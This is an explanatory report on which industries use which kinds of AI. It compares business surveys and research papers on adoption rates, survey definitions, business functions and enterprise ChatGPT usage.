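# Which industries use which kinds of AI, and why

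## The kinds of AI, the functions of a firm, and how surveys count use

The kinds of artificial intelligence that businesses use differ by industry. Carmakers report using robots, telecoms companies report using chatbots to answer customers, and retailers report using tools for marketing and sales. One explanation is that industries adopt the kinds of AI that they both have data for and need in their daily operations. But generative AI, the software behind ChatGPT and similar products, has been found in much the same office work whatever a firm sells, which counts against this explanation. Where AI will first show up in output and jobs depends partly on which view is closer to the truth.

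Most of the evidence comes from surveys, whose results differ widely. In McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* (2025), 88% of participants in a global survey reported that their organisations used AI. A few months later, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, put the share of American firms using AI at 18%. Both numbers are valid, but they measure different things, starting with what qualifies as AI.

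### What goes in and what comes out

An AI capability is a type of task an AI system performs. Most capabilities rely on machine learning, but surveys also use "machine learning" as the name of one capability, in which a model uses records of past cases to predict a number or category for a new one. For example, a bank can use loan histories to estimate the chance that an applicant will default. This capability is also called predictive AI.

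Computer vision identifies objects, people or defects in images or video, so a factory can use it to spot scratched parts. Text analysis turns written language into data that a database can hold. An insurer might use it to sort claim letters by type of damage. Speech recognition turns sound into text, for example to transcribe calls. Text generation uses a prompt or some data to produce new prose or program code, such as a product description for a web shop. Generative AI is the wider term, which also covers models that produce pictures, audio and video. A virtual agent, or chatbot, answers customers' questions. It is more a product built from these technologies than a separate one, using text analysis or speech recognition to process the question and some form of generation to produce the answer.

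Robotic process automation (RPA) is software, not a physical robot. It reads the screens and files of other programs and makes the entries a clerk would have made, such as copying an invoice total into an accounting system. Physical robotics turns instructions, sometimes combined with sensor readings, into movement, as when an arm welds a car door. An autonomous vehicle uses sensor readings to control its steering and speed. Driverless warehouse carts are a simple example.

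Surveys divide AI into different categories. McKinsey's 2018 survey covered nine capabilities, which Supply Chain Dive listed. Eurostat's *Community Survey on ICT Usage and E-Commerce in Enterprises* (2021), the model questionnaire for national surveys across the EU, has seven. By 2025 there were eight, as STATEC's *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025), the Luxembourg version, shows. The Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey asked about a longer list of technologies in use in 2017, five of which economists usually count as AI.

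| Capability | McKinsey, 2018 | EU, 2021 | EU, 2025 | US, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning on records | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Computer vision | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Text analysis | yes | yes | yes | yes, as natural language processing |
| Speech recognition | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Text generation | yes | yes | yes, with program code | no separate entry |
| Picture, video and audio generation | no | no | yes | no |
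| Virtual agents | yes | no separate entry | no separate entry | no |
| RPA | yes | only if AI-based | only if AI-based | no |
| Physical robotics | yes | only if autonomous | only if autonomous | separate, outside the five |
| Autonomous vehicles | yes | same entry as robots | same entry as robots | automated guided vehicles |

The list of AI technologies in a survey limits what researchers can learn from it. European statisticians could not have discovered that telecoms companies stand out for virtual agents, because virtual agents are not on their list. The questionnaires mention chatbots as examples of AI, in the general definition and under purposes such as marketing, but have no separate question about them. Adding technologies to the list also makes it harder to compare figures over time. According to the European Data Portal, the share of EU businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021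 to 20.0% in 2025. A firm whose only AI is an image generator for its advertisements counts in the 2025 figure but would not have counted in the 2021 figure.

### Scripts and welding arms

Two entries in the table are contentious, the first being RPA. In its plain form, RPA follows rules that a person wrote. For example, if the total is always in the same corner of an invoice, a script can copy it without any learning. Once suppliers send invoices in a hundred layouts, the firm needs a model that can find the total wherever it is, and few people would deny that this is AI. Eurostat asks only about RPA based on AI technologies. McKinsey's list and *Proposed Supplement Questions*, a draft list for the Census Bureau's supplementary questions on AI, had no such condition.

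Respondents may struggle to apply Eurostat's line between AI and other automation, because many of them bought their software and have never seen how it works. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that 53% of the firms using AI in 2021 had purchased ready-made commercial systems. The slides in ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025) list "background automation" among the things that make it hard to decide what counts. This difficulty matters because workflow automation, which includes RPA, was the most common AI technology in the EU in 2021, used by 3% of all firms and 15% of large ones. An unknown share of that is probably ordinary scripting.

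Surveys also differ on whether robots count as AI. Eurostat defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator that works in three or more axes. It doesn't have to see or learn, so a welding arm that repeats one path all day is a robot. It is not AI, however, because Eurostat's AI entry requires "autonomous decisions based on observation of surroundings". The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta uses a looser definition in its survey of business executives. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the bank offered executives seven categories of AI technology, one of which was simply "Robotics". A car plant full of repeating arms could therefore count as an AI adopter under the Atlanta definition but not under Eurostat's. The difference hardly matters for a law firm, so the choice of definition can change the ranking of industries as well as the overall level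 of adoption.

### Functions and applications

A business function is a kind of work inside a firm. The questionnaire in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) lists fifteen, from production of goods to legal and compliance. The EU questionnaires list seven "purposes", which only roughly match these functions. Between 2021 and 2025, accounting and research gained their own boxes, while human resources lost its box and became an example under administration.

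A core function makes what the industry sells, such as assembly in carmaking or underwriting in insurance, where the insurer decides which risks to accept and at what price. A support function is one that firms in nearly every industry have, such as marketing, accounting or IT. The same work can be core in one industry and support in another. Writing software is core for a software company but support for a hospital, and bookkeeping is core for an accountancy practice. Retail is hard to classify because every firm sells things, but selling is nearly all of a shop's business. Eurostat's glossary has a similar split but divides processes differently, grouping marketing and sales with manufacturing as "operational" and treating accounting and recruitment as "supporting".

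*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) defines an application as a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose. Using computer vision to find defects on a production line and using it to check an employee's face at login are therefore different applications, though the software may be similar. A firm can have dozens of applications, but a survey question about whether it "uses AI" records them all as a single yes.

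### Ten invented firms

An adoption rate is the share of firms that report using AI, and it can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose ten firms have 1,000 workers between them. Firm A has 600, Firm B has 240, and the other eight have 20 each. Firm A and three of the small firms use AI. Firm A uses it in marketing and production, two of the small firms use it in marketing, and the third uses it in accounting.

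| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-weighted adoption rate | 4 of 10 firms | 40% |
| Employment-weighted adoption rate | (600 + 3 × 20) of 1,000 workers | 66% |
| Marketing, share of all firms | 3 of 10 firms | 30% |
| Marketing, share of AI users | 3 of 4 firms | 75% |
| Production, share of all firms | 1 of 10 firms | 10% |
| Production, share of AI users | 1 of 4 firms | 25% |

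The employment-weighted rate is the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI somewhere. If only five people in Firm A's marketing office use AI, all 600 of the firm's workers count, so a rate of 66% does not mean that 66 workers in every 100 use AI themselves.

Function shares can also mislead, because published figures often count only the firms that use AI. If one of ten firms in a second industry uses AI, and uses it in marketing, marketing's share is 100% of AI users but 10% of all firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 52% of firms using AI use it in sales and marketing. Since only 18% of firms use AI, that is roughly 9% of American firms.

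### From 18% to 88%

McKinsey's 88% comes from a survey of 1,993 people at all levels of their organisations. Each reported on the whole organisation, so one team's regular use in a company of 50,000 was enough for a yes. The next round, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), again found nearly nine in ten. Of its 1,719 participants, 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, but this doesn't adjust the balance between large and small firms.

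According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees each year and contacts about 200,000 of them every two weeks. Each business's answer counts equally, whatever its size, apart from adjustments for sampling and for businesses that do not reply. Many do not reply because the survey is voluntary. Allen reports about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 workers, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment.

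Firm size explains only part of the gap. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 workers reported using AI. The highest rates in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 50% to 60% for very large firms in information, professional services and finance, are still well below 88%.

The Atlanta Fed's survey allows a cleaner test, because it covers the same country at nearly the same time. Its employment-weighted rate for November 2025 was 78%, 60 points above the Census figure. Allen attributes a considerable share of that gap to the mix of firm sizes. But a month after that analysis, the Census Bureau published its own employment-weighted rate, which was 32%, so weighting by employment closes 14 of the 60 points. Much of the rest must come from who answers and what they think the question means. The Atlanta Fed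 let executives tick any of seven named technologies, while the Census Bureau asked one yes-or-no question about the previous two weeks. Allen suggests that Census respondents may have taken the question to mean substantial use, while senior leaders may feel some pressure to report AI. Respondents who didn't know whether their firm used AI explain little of the gap. They made up 10% to 11% of Census respondents, and if all of them worked at firms using AI, the Census rate before employment weighting would still be under 30%.

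Some evidence suggests that the official figures are too low. In a population survey that Allen cites, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. The Census working paper also reports 41%, but as the share of employment at firms where any workers use AI for their tasks. The second share should be clearly larger, since hardly any firm has every worker using AI. The two surveys cover somewhat different populations, but the most likely explanation is that the people who fill in the Census form do not know about all of their colleagues' AI use.

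The wording of a survey question can change the reported rate as much as sampling can. Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". From November, it asked about use in any business function. Castellacci cites a comparison in which 7% of US firms reported using AI under the old wording and 17% under the new one. The effect differed by industry. By Allen's figures, the reported rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where it went from under 5% to about 12%. A manufacturer that used AI only for advertising could truthfully answer no to the old question, whereas a law firm that used it to draft contracts had to answer yes to both. A federal shutdown also stopped data collection from 6 October to 16 November, which left a gap in the series at the point where the wording changed.

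McKinsey has also changed what its survey counts as AI use. In 2017 an organisation counted if it used AI in a core part of the business or at scale, and 20% did. In 2018 it needed only to have embedded one AI capability in its processes or products, and the share rose to nearly half. Since 2020, adoption in at least one function has been enough. Only 7% of the 2025 respondents said their organisations had fully scaled AI, so the 2017 question would probably have put 2025 adoption far below the reported 88%.

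Gaps in coverage also limit comparisons between industries. The U.S. Census Bureau includes in its national total businesses that operate in several sectors, but leaves them out of every sector's total, so the industry figures omit many of the largest companies. The EU survey requires coverage only of firms with ten or more workers and excludes finance and health care (Eurostat, 2025), so evidence on banks, insurers and hospitals has to come from other sources.

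## The claim that firms put AI where their industry creates value

If AI is useful mainly in an industry's core function, then carmakers, insurers and shops should end up with different kinds of it. The argument has three premises:

1. Industries earn their money through different business functions.
2. Those functions produce different data.
3. AI capabilities need different data.

The kinds of AI that firms use should therefore differ by industry. Assembly lines produce camera images and sensor readings and involve physical steps, which suits computer vision and robots. An insurer's past policies and claims suit predictive AI, and the letters attached to them suit text analysis. Telecoms companies constantly receive similar questions about bills and faults, which suits virtual agents.

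The conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true. Nearly every firm, including carmakers and insurers, has invoices and job applications to process and a computer network to protect. If firms used AI for these tasks first, carmakers and insurers would use much the same AI. The argument therefore also needs the premise that firms put AI into their core function first. The consultancy McKinsey calls this "following the money", but the phrase could mean putting AI where a firm earns the most or where AI would add the most profit. A firm that wants profit should do the latter, which may not be in its core function. For example, selling earns a retailer the most, but if its staff already set prices well, AI might save more money in the warehouse.

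### McKinsey's surveys from 2018 to 2022

In February 2018 McKinsey surveyed 2,135 people online about nine AI capabilities. In McKinsey's *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018), half of the respondents in automotive and assembly said their companies had embedded physical robotics in at least one function, compared with 16% of all respondents. Robots and autonomous vehicles were the least common of the nine capabilities overall, which McKinsey attributed to how few industries had a clear use for them. The claim that firms put AI where their industry creates value came from the figures on business functions, where 52% of retail respondents used AI in marketing and sales, compared with 29% of all respondents.

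Some of the 50% automotive figure may reflect older automation, because McKinsey's list also covered repeating welding arms, which carmakers had used long before machine learning was of much use to them. The 52% retail figure represents about 24 of 46 respondents, all from organisations that had at least piloted AI. Even a random sample of 46 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Retailers probably did lean towards marketing and sales, but the sample is too small to say precisely how strongly.

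In the 2019 round of McKinsey's *Global AI Survey*, consumer-goods companies tended to use physical robotics and telecoms companies virtual agents. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2020*, Michael Chui, a partner at the firm's research arm, wrote that companies were still "following the money" by using AI in the areas most fundamental to value in their sector. The 2020 survey asked for the first time about deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks. Among high-tech and telecoms respondents, 30% said their companies had embedded it, compared with 16% of all respondents.

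In 2020, companies across all industries most often used AI in service operations, product or service development, and marketing and sales, as they had in 2019. A high figure for service operations could count for or against the claim, because McKinsey includes field service, customer care and the back office in that category. Answering customers is close to the main business of a telecoms company, while the back office is a support function.

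McKinsey also inferred where each industry creates value rather than measuring it. It did ask respondents how much value AI had produced in each function, and their answers fit the claim less well. In 2018 more than half of the respondents who used AI in manufacturing or in risk reported significant value from it, compared with 35% of those who used it in marketing and sales, the function that retailers favoured. The order had changed by McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022), where marketing and sales was among the functions with the largest reported revenue effects. Supply-chain management had the most reports of lower costs, from 52% of the respondents who used AI there, yet only 9% of AI adopters used AI to optimise their logistics networks, while 24% used it to optimise service operations. These figures do not prove that firms were ignoring easy savings, because McKinsey asked about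 returns only where a firm already used AI, which would mostly have excluded firms with no prospect of savings in their supply chains.

### The industry-by-capability table in the 2023 AI Index

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the fullest breakdown of McKinsey's capability data. It uses the 2022 survey, in which McKinsey put the capability question only to the 744 of 1,492 respondents whose organisations had adopted AI. An industry therefore does not score low merely because few of its firms use AI. The table shows ten of the sixteen capabilities, as percentages of respondents.

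| Capability | All industries | Business, legal and professional services | Consumer goods and retail | Financial services | Health care and pharma | High tech and telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPA | 39 | 46 | 25 | 47 | 16 | 48 |
| Computer vision | 34 | 32 | 33 | 24 | 32 | 37 |
| Text analysis | 33 | 34 | 22 | 42 | 29 | 40 |
| Virtual agents | 33 | 30 | 40 | 33 | 14 | 43 |
| Deep learning | 30 | 37 | 36 | 22 | 18 | 45 |
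| Recommender systems | 25 | 23 | 32 | 30 | 16 | 34 |
| Speech recognition | 23 | 22 | 11 | 30 | 12 | 29 |
| Physical robotics | 20 | 19 | 24 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| Facial recognition | 18 | 11 | 19 | 24 | 5 | 16 |
| Text generation | 18 | 12 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 24 |

Much of this fits the claim. Financial firms lead in text analysis and in facial recognition, which a bank can use to check a customer's identity. Retailers and makers of consumer goods are above average in virtual agents and in recommender systems, which suggest products a customer might buy. As in 2019, use of physical robotics is highest in the group that contains consumer goods, and use of virtual agents is highest in the group that contains telecoms.

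Health organisations that use AI favour computer vision, as one would expect of an industry full of scans, although they report less of it than high-tech firms do. Computer vision has a share of 32% in health care, 2.3 times the industry's average of 14% for the capabilities in the full table. Across all industries, it has only 1.4 times the average share. Health care is below the overall figure on all sixteen capabilities, so this preference is visible only when computer vision is compared with health care's own average.

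RPA is harder to reconcile with the claim. It is the most common capability in professional services, in finance, and in high tech and telecoms, three industries that sell very different things. RPA needs little industry-specific data, and most offices have tasks it can do. Computer vision is also spread more evenly than the claim implies, with shares between 32% and 37% in every group except finance.

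Stanford HAI's table has no column for carmaking or other manufacturing, where physical robotics should stand out. The overall figure for robotics, 20%, is higher than in four of the five groups shown, so respondents from the missing industries probably pulled it up. Surprisingly, 19% of respondents in business, legal and professional services reported robots. Some may have misread the question, or the sample may have been small. In McKinsey's 2020 survey, 58 AI adopters in consumer goods and retail and 67 in health care answered one of the questions. If the 2022 groups were of similar size, a ten-point gap between two industries could easily be due to chance.

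### Eurostat's figures by sector and purpose

Official statistics come from a better sample. In early 2021, national statistical offices surveyed 148,000 of the EU's 1.5 million firms with at least ten workers and asked those that used AI what they used it for. Eurostat reports the most common purpose in each of eight sectors.

| Sector | Leading purpose | Share of the sector's AI users |
|---|---|---|
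| Manufacturing | production processes | 40% |
| Retail | marketing or sales | 40% |
| Accommodation | marketing or sales | 38% |
| Information and communication | computer security | 33% |
| Electricity, gas and water | computer security | 31% |
| Transport and storage | computer security | 28% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | business administration | 28% |
| Real estate | business administration | 25% |

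Manufacturing and retail fit the claim. Firm size could explain part of the manufacturing result, because 33% of large firms using AI named production as a purpose, compared with 17% of small ones. But the figure for manufacturing is 40%, higher than the figure for large firms, so size cannot explain all of it.

The other six sectors give the claim much less support. Hotels earn their money by lodging guests, so marketing is a support function for them, even though they depend on bookings. Transport firms could choose logistics, their core function, but most often named computer security. Electricity and water companies could choose production processes but also named security. Across all sectors, the most common uses were security (24% of AI users) and administration (23%), both of which nearly every firm needs.

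Some of these mismatches may come from the form. In 2021 it had no box for research, so a software company that used AI to develop its products could have left its main use unrecorded or put it under another heading. Administration may also be close to core work for some professional firms, such as accountancy practices. Neither explanation applies to the transport companies or the utilities.

The shares also cover only the small groups of firms that used AI. Fewer than 10% of manufacturers used AI in 2021, so fewer than 4% of all manufacturers used it in production. In information and communication, 25% of firms used AI, and about 8% of all firms in the sector used it for security. AI for security was therefore more common among information and communication firms than AI for production was among manufacturers.

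Eurostat's figures on technologies support the same conclusion. Information and communication firms favoured machine learning (15% of all firms in the sector) and text analysis (12%). In professional services, 7% of firms used speech recognition and 6% used each of text analysis, machine learning and workflow automation, so no technology stood out. In the remaining sectors, no technology was used by more than 4% of firms, so a clear speciality would be hard to see.

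### The French evidence on technologies and functions

*Decoding AI* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2026) is the most careful test so far. It starts from the idea of "data-task alignment": AI technologies differ in the data they process best, such as numbers, text or images, and business functions differ in the data they generate and can analyse. A function should therefore end up with the technologies that fit its data, and a sector with those that fit its main functions.

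Calvino and Fontanelli also hypothesise that some technologies do things every business function needs, such as finding patterns in records, processing text and automating routine decisions. These technologies should spread widely and support the more specialised ones. If both this hypothesis and their claim about where industries create value are right, only some kinds of AI will be concentrated in particular industries.

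The study used two rounds of the French statistical office's survey on information technology, covering AI use in 2020 and 2022. Each round sampled about 9,000 firms, including every firm with more than 500 employees. The minimum size was ten workers in 2020 and five in 2022. Across both rounds, 17,816 firms answered the questions on AI technologies and 17,170 answered those on business functions. The study weighted the results to represent the French firms the survey covers, which do not include banks, insurers or hospitals.

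Only 6.2% of firms used any AI. The three most common technologies were machine learning on records, text analysis, and a category covering automation and decision support, which includes AI-based robotic process automation. About 44% of the firms that used AI used more than one technology. Fewer than 1% of all firms used autonomous movement, meaning robots and vehicles that steer by observing their surroundings.

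Before generative AI was widely available, French firms as a whole used AI most often for what Calvino and Fontanelli call organisational processes, a category that combines administration and management with human resources in the 2020 data and with accounting in the 2022 data. Research and development came second and computer security third, followed by commercial activities, production and logistics. Calvino and Fontanelli suggest that commercial uses were rare because they need customer data, which mainly large firms and shops have, and that production uses were rare because AI is hard to apply to physical processes.

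Calvino and Fontanelli conclude that sectors use AI most in the functions closest to their main activity. Firms in each sector except construction, where AI use was lowest, concentrated on one to three technologies. Manufacturers favoured autonomous movement together with automation and decision support, and used AI mostly in production. Transport and storage firms favoured computer vision, which can track goods and monitor sites. Firms in administrative services, which handle large numbers of documents, favoured text analysis. Information and communication firms relied on machine learning and used AI mostly for research and development, the purpose that Eurostat's 2021 survey did not list. Wholesalers, retailers and the combined group of hotels, restaurants and real estate firms used AI mostly for commercial activities.

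That conclusion holds for manufacturing and for information and communication, but less well elsewhere. Wholesalers and retailers used AI for a distinctive function, but the three technologies they favoured (text analysis, machine learning, and automation and decision support) were also the three most common in France as a whole. In professional and scientific services, firms most often used AI for organisational processes, which was also the most common function nationally. Administration is arguably the main activity of an accountant, but hardly that of an architect or a testing laboratory. Use of AI in logistics was limited in every sector, including transport.

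The French survey of 2021 was one of the national surveys behind Eurostat's EU figures, so the agreement between the two on manufacturing and retail is not independent confirmation.

### What the probit model adds

Calvino and Fontanelli tested whether AI technologies are tied to particular functions or whether certain firms simply use many technologies in many functions, which the sector shares cannot show. They estimated a probit model, a standard method for relating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome to several characteristics at once. The outcome was whether a firm used AI in a given function. The characteristics were the AI technologies the firm used, its size and age, its broadband speed, and its use of cloud computing, business-management software and online sales. The model also held constant the combination of sector, region and year.

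The figures below are Calvino and Fontanelli's estimates of the difference in probability, in percentage points, associated with using each technology. A dash marks an estimate that is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

| Technology | Commercial | Production | Organisational | Logistics | Security | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text analysis | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
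| Machine learning on records | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | – | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Automation and decision support | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 | – | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Computer vision | – | 0.7 | – | – | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Speech recognition | – | – | 1.9 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Text generation | 1.1 | – | – | – | 1.3 | – |
| Autonomous movement | – | 2.1 | – | 1.2 | – | – |

A firm with autonomous machines was thus 2.1 percentage points more likely to use AI in production than an otherwise similar firm without them. This is a large difference, given that only 6.2% of firms used AI for any purpose. The results barely changed when Calvino and Fontanelli measured firm size by sales instead of employees, or when they added labour productivity to the model. The research column covers 8,895 firms, about half as many as the other columns, because only the 2022 survey included a question about research.

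Both hypotheses are fairly well supported. Text analysis was associated with AI use in all six functions, and machine learning and automation with AI use in five. Autonomous movement was associated only with production and logistics, the two functions that consist largely of moving and shaping things. Apart from their links to security, speech recognition was associated only with office work and text generation only with selling. The specialised technologies are therefore tied to particular functions, but the common ones only weakly. Since the common ones account for most of the AI that French firms used, two industries can easily use similar technologies while differing in a few rare ones.

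The model has two limits as evidence for the wider claim. First, Calvino and Fontanelli held the sector constant, comparing manufacturers with manufacturers and retailers with retailers. They showed that technologies match functions within a sector, but the evidence that sectors differ still comes from the simple shares. Second, firms listed their technologies and functions separately in the survey, so Calvino and Fontanelli had to infer which technology was used for which function from the answers that tended to occur together.

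Some of the match also comes from how the functions are defined. The listed examples include assembly-line robots for production, pick-and-pack robots for logistics, and chatbots for commercial activities. A firm with an assembly robot that senses its surroundings would be unlikely to tick anything but production, whatever its reason for buying the robot.

Data-task alignment explains the computer security column worst. Six of the seven technologies were associated with it, including text generation, although security work mostly involves network records. Calvino and Fontanelli suggest that defending against attacks takes many different tools. It is at least as likely that firms with an unusually wide range of AI also have more to protect, or bought security products with AI built in, and that the model's controls for size and digital tools did not fully capture this.

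### Correlation, and data from before ChatGPT

Almost all of this evidence is correlational. Firms with plenty of images use computer vision, but they may have collected the images because they had decided to use it. Software suppliers may also shape the pattern. If a supplier offers inspection systems to factories and pricing tools to shops, the two industries will report using different kinds of AI even if their data would have supported the same ones.

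*Factors enhancing AI adoption by firms. Evidence from France* (Lo Turco and Sterlacchini, 2026) gets closer to cause and effect by following firms over time. It takes firms that took part in two rounds of the French survey and relates their characteristics in 2018 to whether they first used AI in 2020. Firms that already collected customer information through their websites, had data security systems or trained employees in information technology were more likely to start using AI, though how much each factor mattered depended on the business function. The data collection came before the AI, as the claim requires. But firms that collected customer data in 2018 may have been better managed or more interested in technology than their competitors, and such firms would probably have tried AI early anyway.

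The evidence also largely predates ChatGPT, which appeared at the end of 2022. Eurostat's figures date from early 2021, and the later French round describes 2022. In McKinsey's 2022 survey, 11% of adopters reported using transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT. Generative AI challenges the premise that different capabilities need different data, because a firm can buy a model trained on other people's text and use it without collecting any records itself. By early 2026, two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, according to Genre and Parpais (2026) of the Banque de France.

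## The uses of AI that every industry shares

American firms, like French ones, use AI largely for work that firms in any industry do. In the winter of 2025–26 the Census Bureau added questions to its fortnightly survey about the use of AI in fifteen business functions. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Distribution, production and sourcing came last. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, concluded that the spread of AI looks "more task oriented than industry oriented". If so, a bakery and a law firm would use AI for much the same things, because both write advertisements and answer emails.

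### What 117,000 businesses reported

About 117,000 businesses answered the extra questions, a response rate of around 10%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Of the firms that used AI, 57% reported using it in three or fewer functions. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. A job posting, an advertisement and a letter to a late-paying customer all involve writing, so one chatbot subscription can serve three functions. The high figure for strategy is harder to interpret because most American firms are small, and in a firm of five people "strategy" may mean that the owner asks a chatbot for ideas.

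Garcia Luna gives a different figure for marketing, about 15% of all firms, well above the 9% implied by an overall adoption rate of 18%. The most likely explanation is that the two questions cover different periods. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that the Census Bureau asked all businesses whether they had used AI at all in the last two weeks, and whether they had used it for each function in the last six months. A shop that wrote its Christmas advertisements with ChatGPT and then stopped could count towards the 15% but not the 18%. The gap would close if such businesses, together with those that answered "don't know" to the two-week question, made up only about 6% of all firms.

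The ranking also favours functions that every firm has. Nearly every firm sells something, but a dentist or an architect has no reason to tick "production of goods". Suppose a tenth of the firms using AI were manufacturers, and all of them used it in production, their core function. Production would still score only about 10% across all users, far below marketing. Distribution and sourcing are at a similar disadvantage because they matter mostly to firms that handle goods. A national ranking therefore can't show whether industries differ.

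McKinsey's surveys avoid this problem by comparing functions within each industry. In 2025 marketing and sales was the leading function for AI use in every sector, while use in other functions varied. Marketing was the retailers' speciality in 2018, but by 2025 it no longer set them apart. McKinsey's industry groups are small, so the order of the other functions in any one industry is uncertain, but the results are roughly what one would expect if firms everywhere used AI for selling and then added uses of their own.

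The Census Bureau changed the wording of its AI question in November 2025, which gives another way to separate core uses from support uses. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, compared the answers before and after. In September, 10% of businesses used AI "in producing goods or services". In November, 17.3% used it in some business function. That suggests that more than half of the users had brought AI into what they sell. This is largely compatible with the low ranking of production, because the September question covered services as well as goods, and so included uses such as a consultant drafting a client's report with ChatGPT.

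The balance between core and support uses differs by industry. Allen's figures on the change of wording imply that roughly two-thirds of the professional firms that use AI would have answered yes to the old question, but only about two-fifths of the manufacturers, who report marketing before production. These fractions are approximate because some firms will have started using AI between the two rounds. The difference is still large, and suggests that "support functions everywhere" describes manufacturers much better than professional firms.

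### Why some industries still use far more AI

AI adoption varies widely by industry, which suggests that firms don't use AI only for work that they all have. In the U.S. Census Bureau's figures for early May 2026, the national adoption rate was 19.8%, but the rate was 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. Garcia Luna reports rates below 10% in construction, transportation, agriculture, and accommodation and food services.

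Industries rank in a similar order in Europe. In Eurostat's 2025 figures, more than 60% of information and communication firms use AI, compared with less than about 12% in construction, transport and accommodation. These levels are already out of date. In Germany, Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports a rise from 26% of firms in 2025 to 37% in 2026. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in a year. In Finnish publishing, content production and ICT services, 96% of firms now use AI, so surveys could distinguish between firms there only by asking what they use it for.

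American use of AI has also grown. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported in December that 25.0% of business establishments used AI, according to the latest Census figure. That is up from 17.3% in November 2025, but earlier figures are not comparable because the survey's wording changed. Among computing and publishing firms, the rate is above 60%.

One explanation for the gaps between industries is that software companies, publishers and banks sell things made largely of text, code and numbers, so a language model can help them make their products as well as advertise them. The NC Department of Commerce's figures on programming fit this explanation. Among businesses that used generative AI, 34% in information and 24% in professional and technical services used it to write or debug code, which was fairly rare in other industries.

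Another explanation is that builders and hauliers have less office work. A construction firm sends invoices and writes bids, but most of its workers are on a site. AI could then spread through the same support functions in every industry and still reach fewer construction firms, because each would benefit less. The reasons firms give for not using AI fit either explanation. The most common one in the Census survey was that AI did not apply to the business. Lack of knowledge about AI was also a common answer, so some of those firms may be wrong, but others, such as a roofer who sees little use for a chatbot, may well be right.

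Eurostat's figures show that text analysis has spread well beyond the information and communication firms that favoured it in 2021. By 2025 it was the most common AI technology in the EU, used by 11.8% of all firms and nearly three in five of those that used any AI. The average EU firm was then about as likely to use it as an information and communication firm had been in 2021.

### What employees ask ChatGPT and Copilot to do

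Usage records don't depend on what a survey respondent knows about colleagues, though each set covers only one product. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. They used an automated classifier to sort about 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations into 60 kinds of task. To compare organisations at the same stage, they looked at each one six months after it adopted the product.

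In every major industry, the most common uses of AI included documentation and technical writing, technical digital work, and communication. Industries differed more when Chatterji and colleagues counted the employees who tried each task at least once in a week than when they counted messages. By the count of employees, workers in finance and insurance were much more likely than others to try financial and tax tasks, and sales and marketing tasks were more common in retail, information, and arts and entertainment than in manufacturing.

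Industries can differ much more in the share of users who try a task than in the share of messages about it. Suppose a bank and a factory each have 100 users who together send 1,000 messages a week. In one week, 40 users at the bank and 10 at the factory ask one tax question each. The share of users who try the task differs by 30 percentage points, but the share of messages differs by only 3. Neither share measures value, because one answer about a tax rule could be worth more to the bank than twenty shortened emails.

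The categories also don't fully separate core work from support work. An engineer drafting a turbine's maintenance manual and a clerk writing up the holiday policy could both fall under documentation and technical writing, though only the engineer is working on something the company sells. Two industries can therefore have nearly identical task profiles while using ChatGPT in quite different parts of the business.

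Some of the variation between industries probably comes from differences in the jobs people do. Engineers were especially likely to ask for technical help and debugging, finance staff for help with finance and tax, and marketing staff for help with marketing. A bank employs more finance staff than a factory does, so its usage would look different even if finance staff used ChatGPT the same way everywhere. This supports Garcia Luna's emphasis on tasks, but industry still matters because an industry's core function largely determines which jobs it has.

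Among listed American companies of similar size, those whose work was more physical, as measured by buildings and equipment per employee, were generally less likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. The association almost vanished when Chatterji and colleagues compared companies within narrowly defined industries. This pattern therefore seems to come mostly from differences between industries, such as steelmaking and software, and much less from differences among steelmakers.

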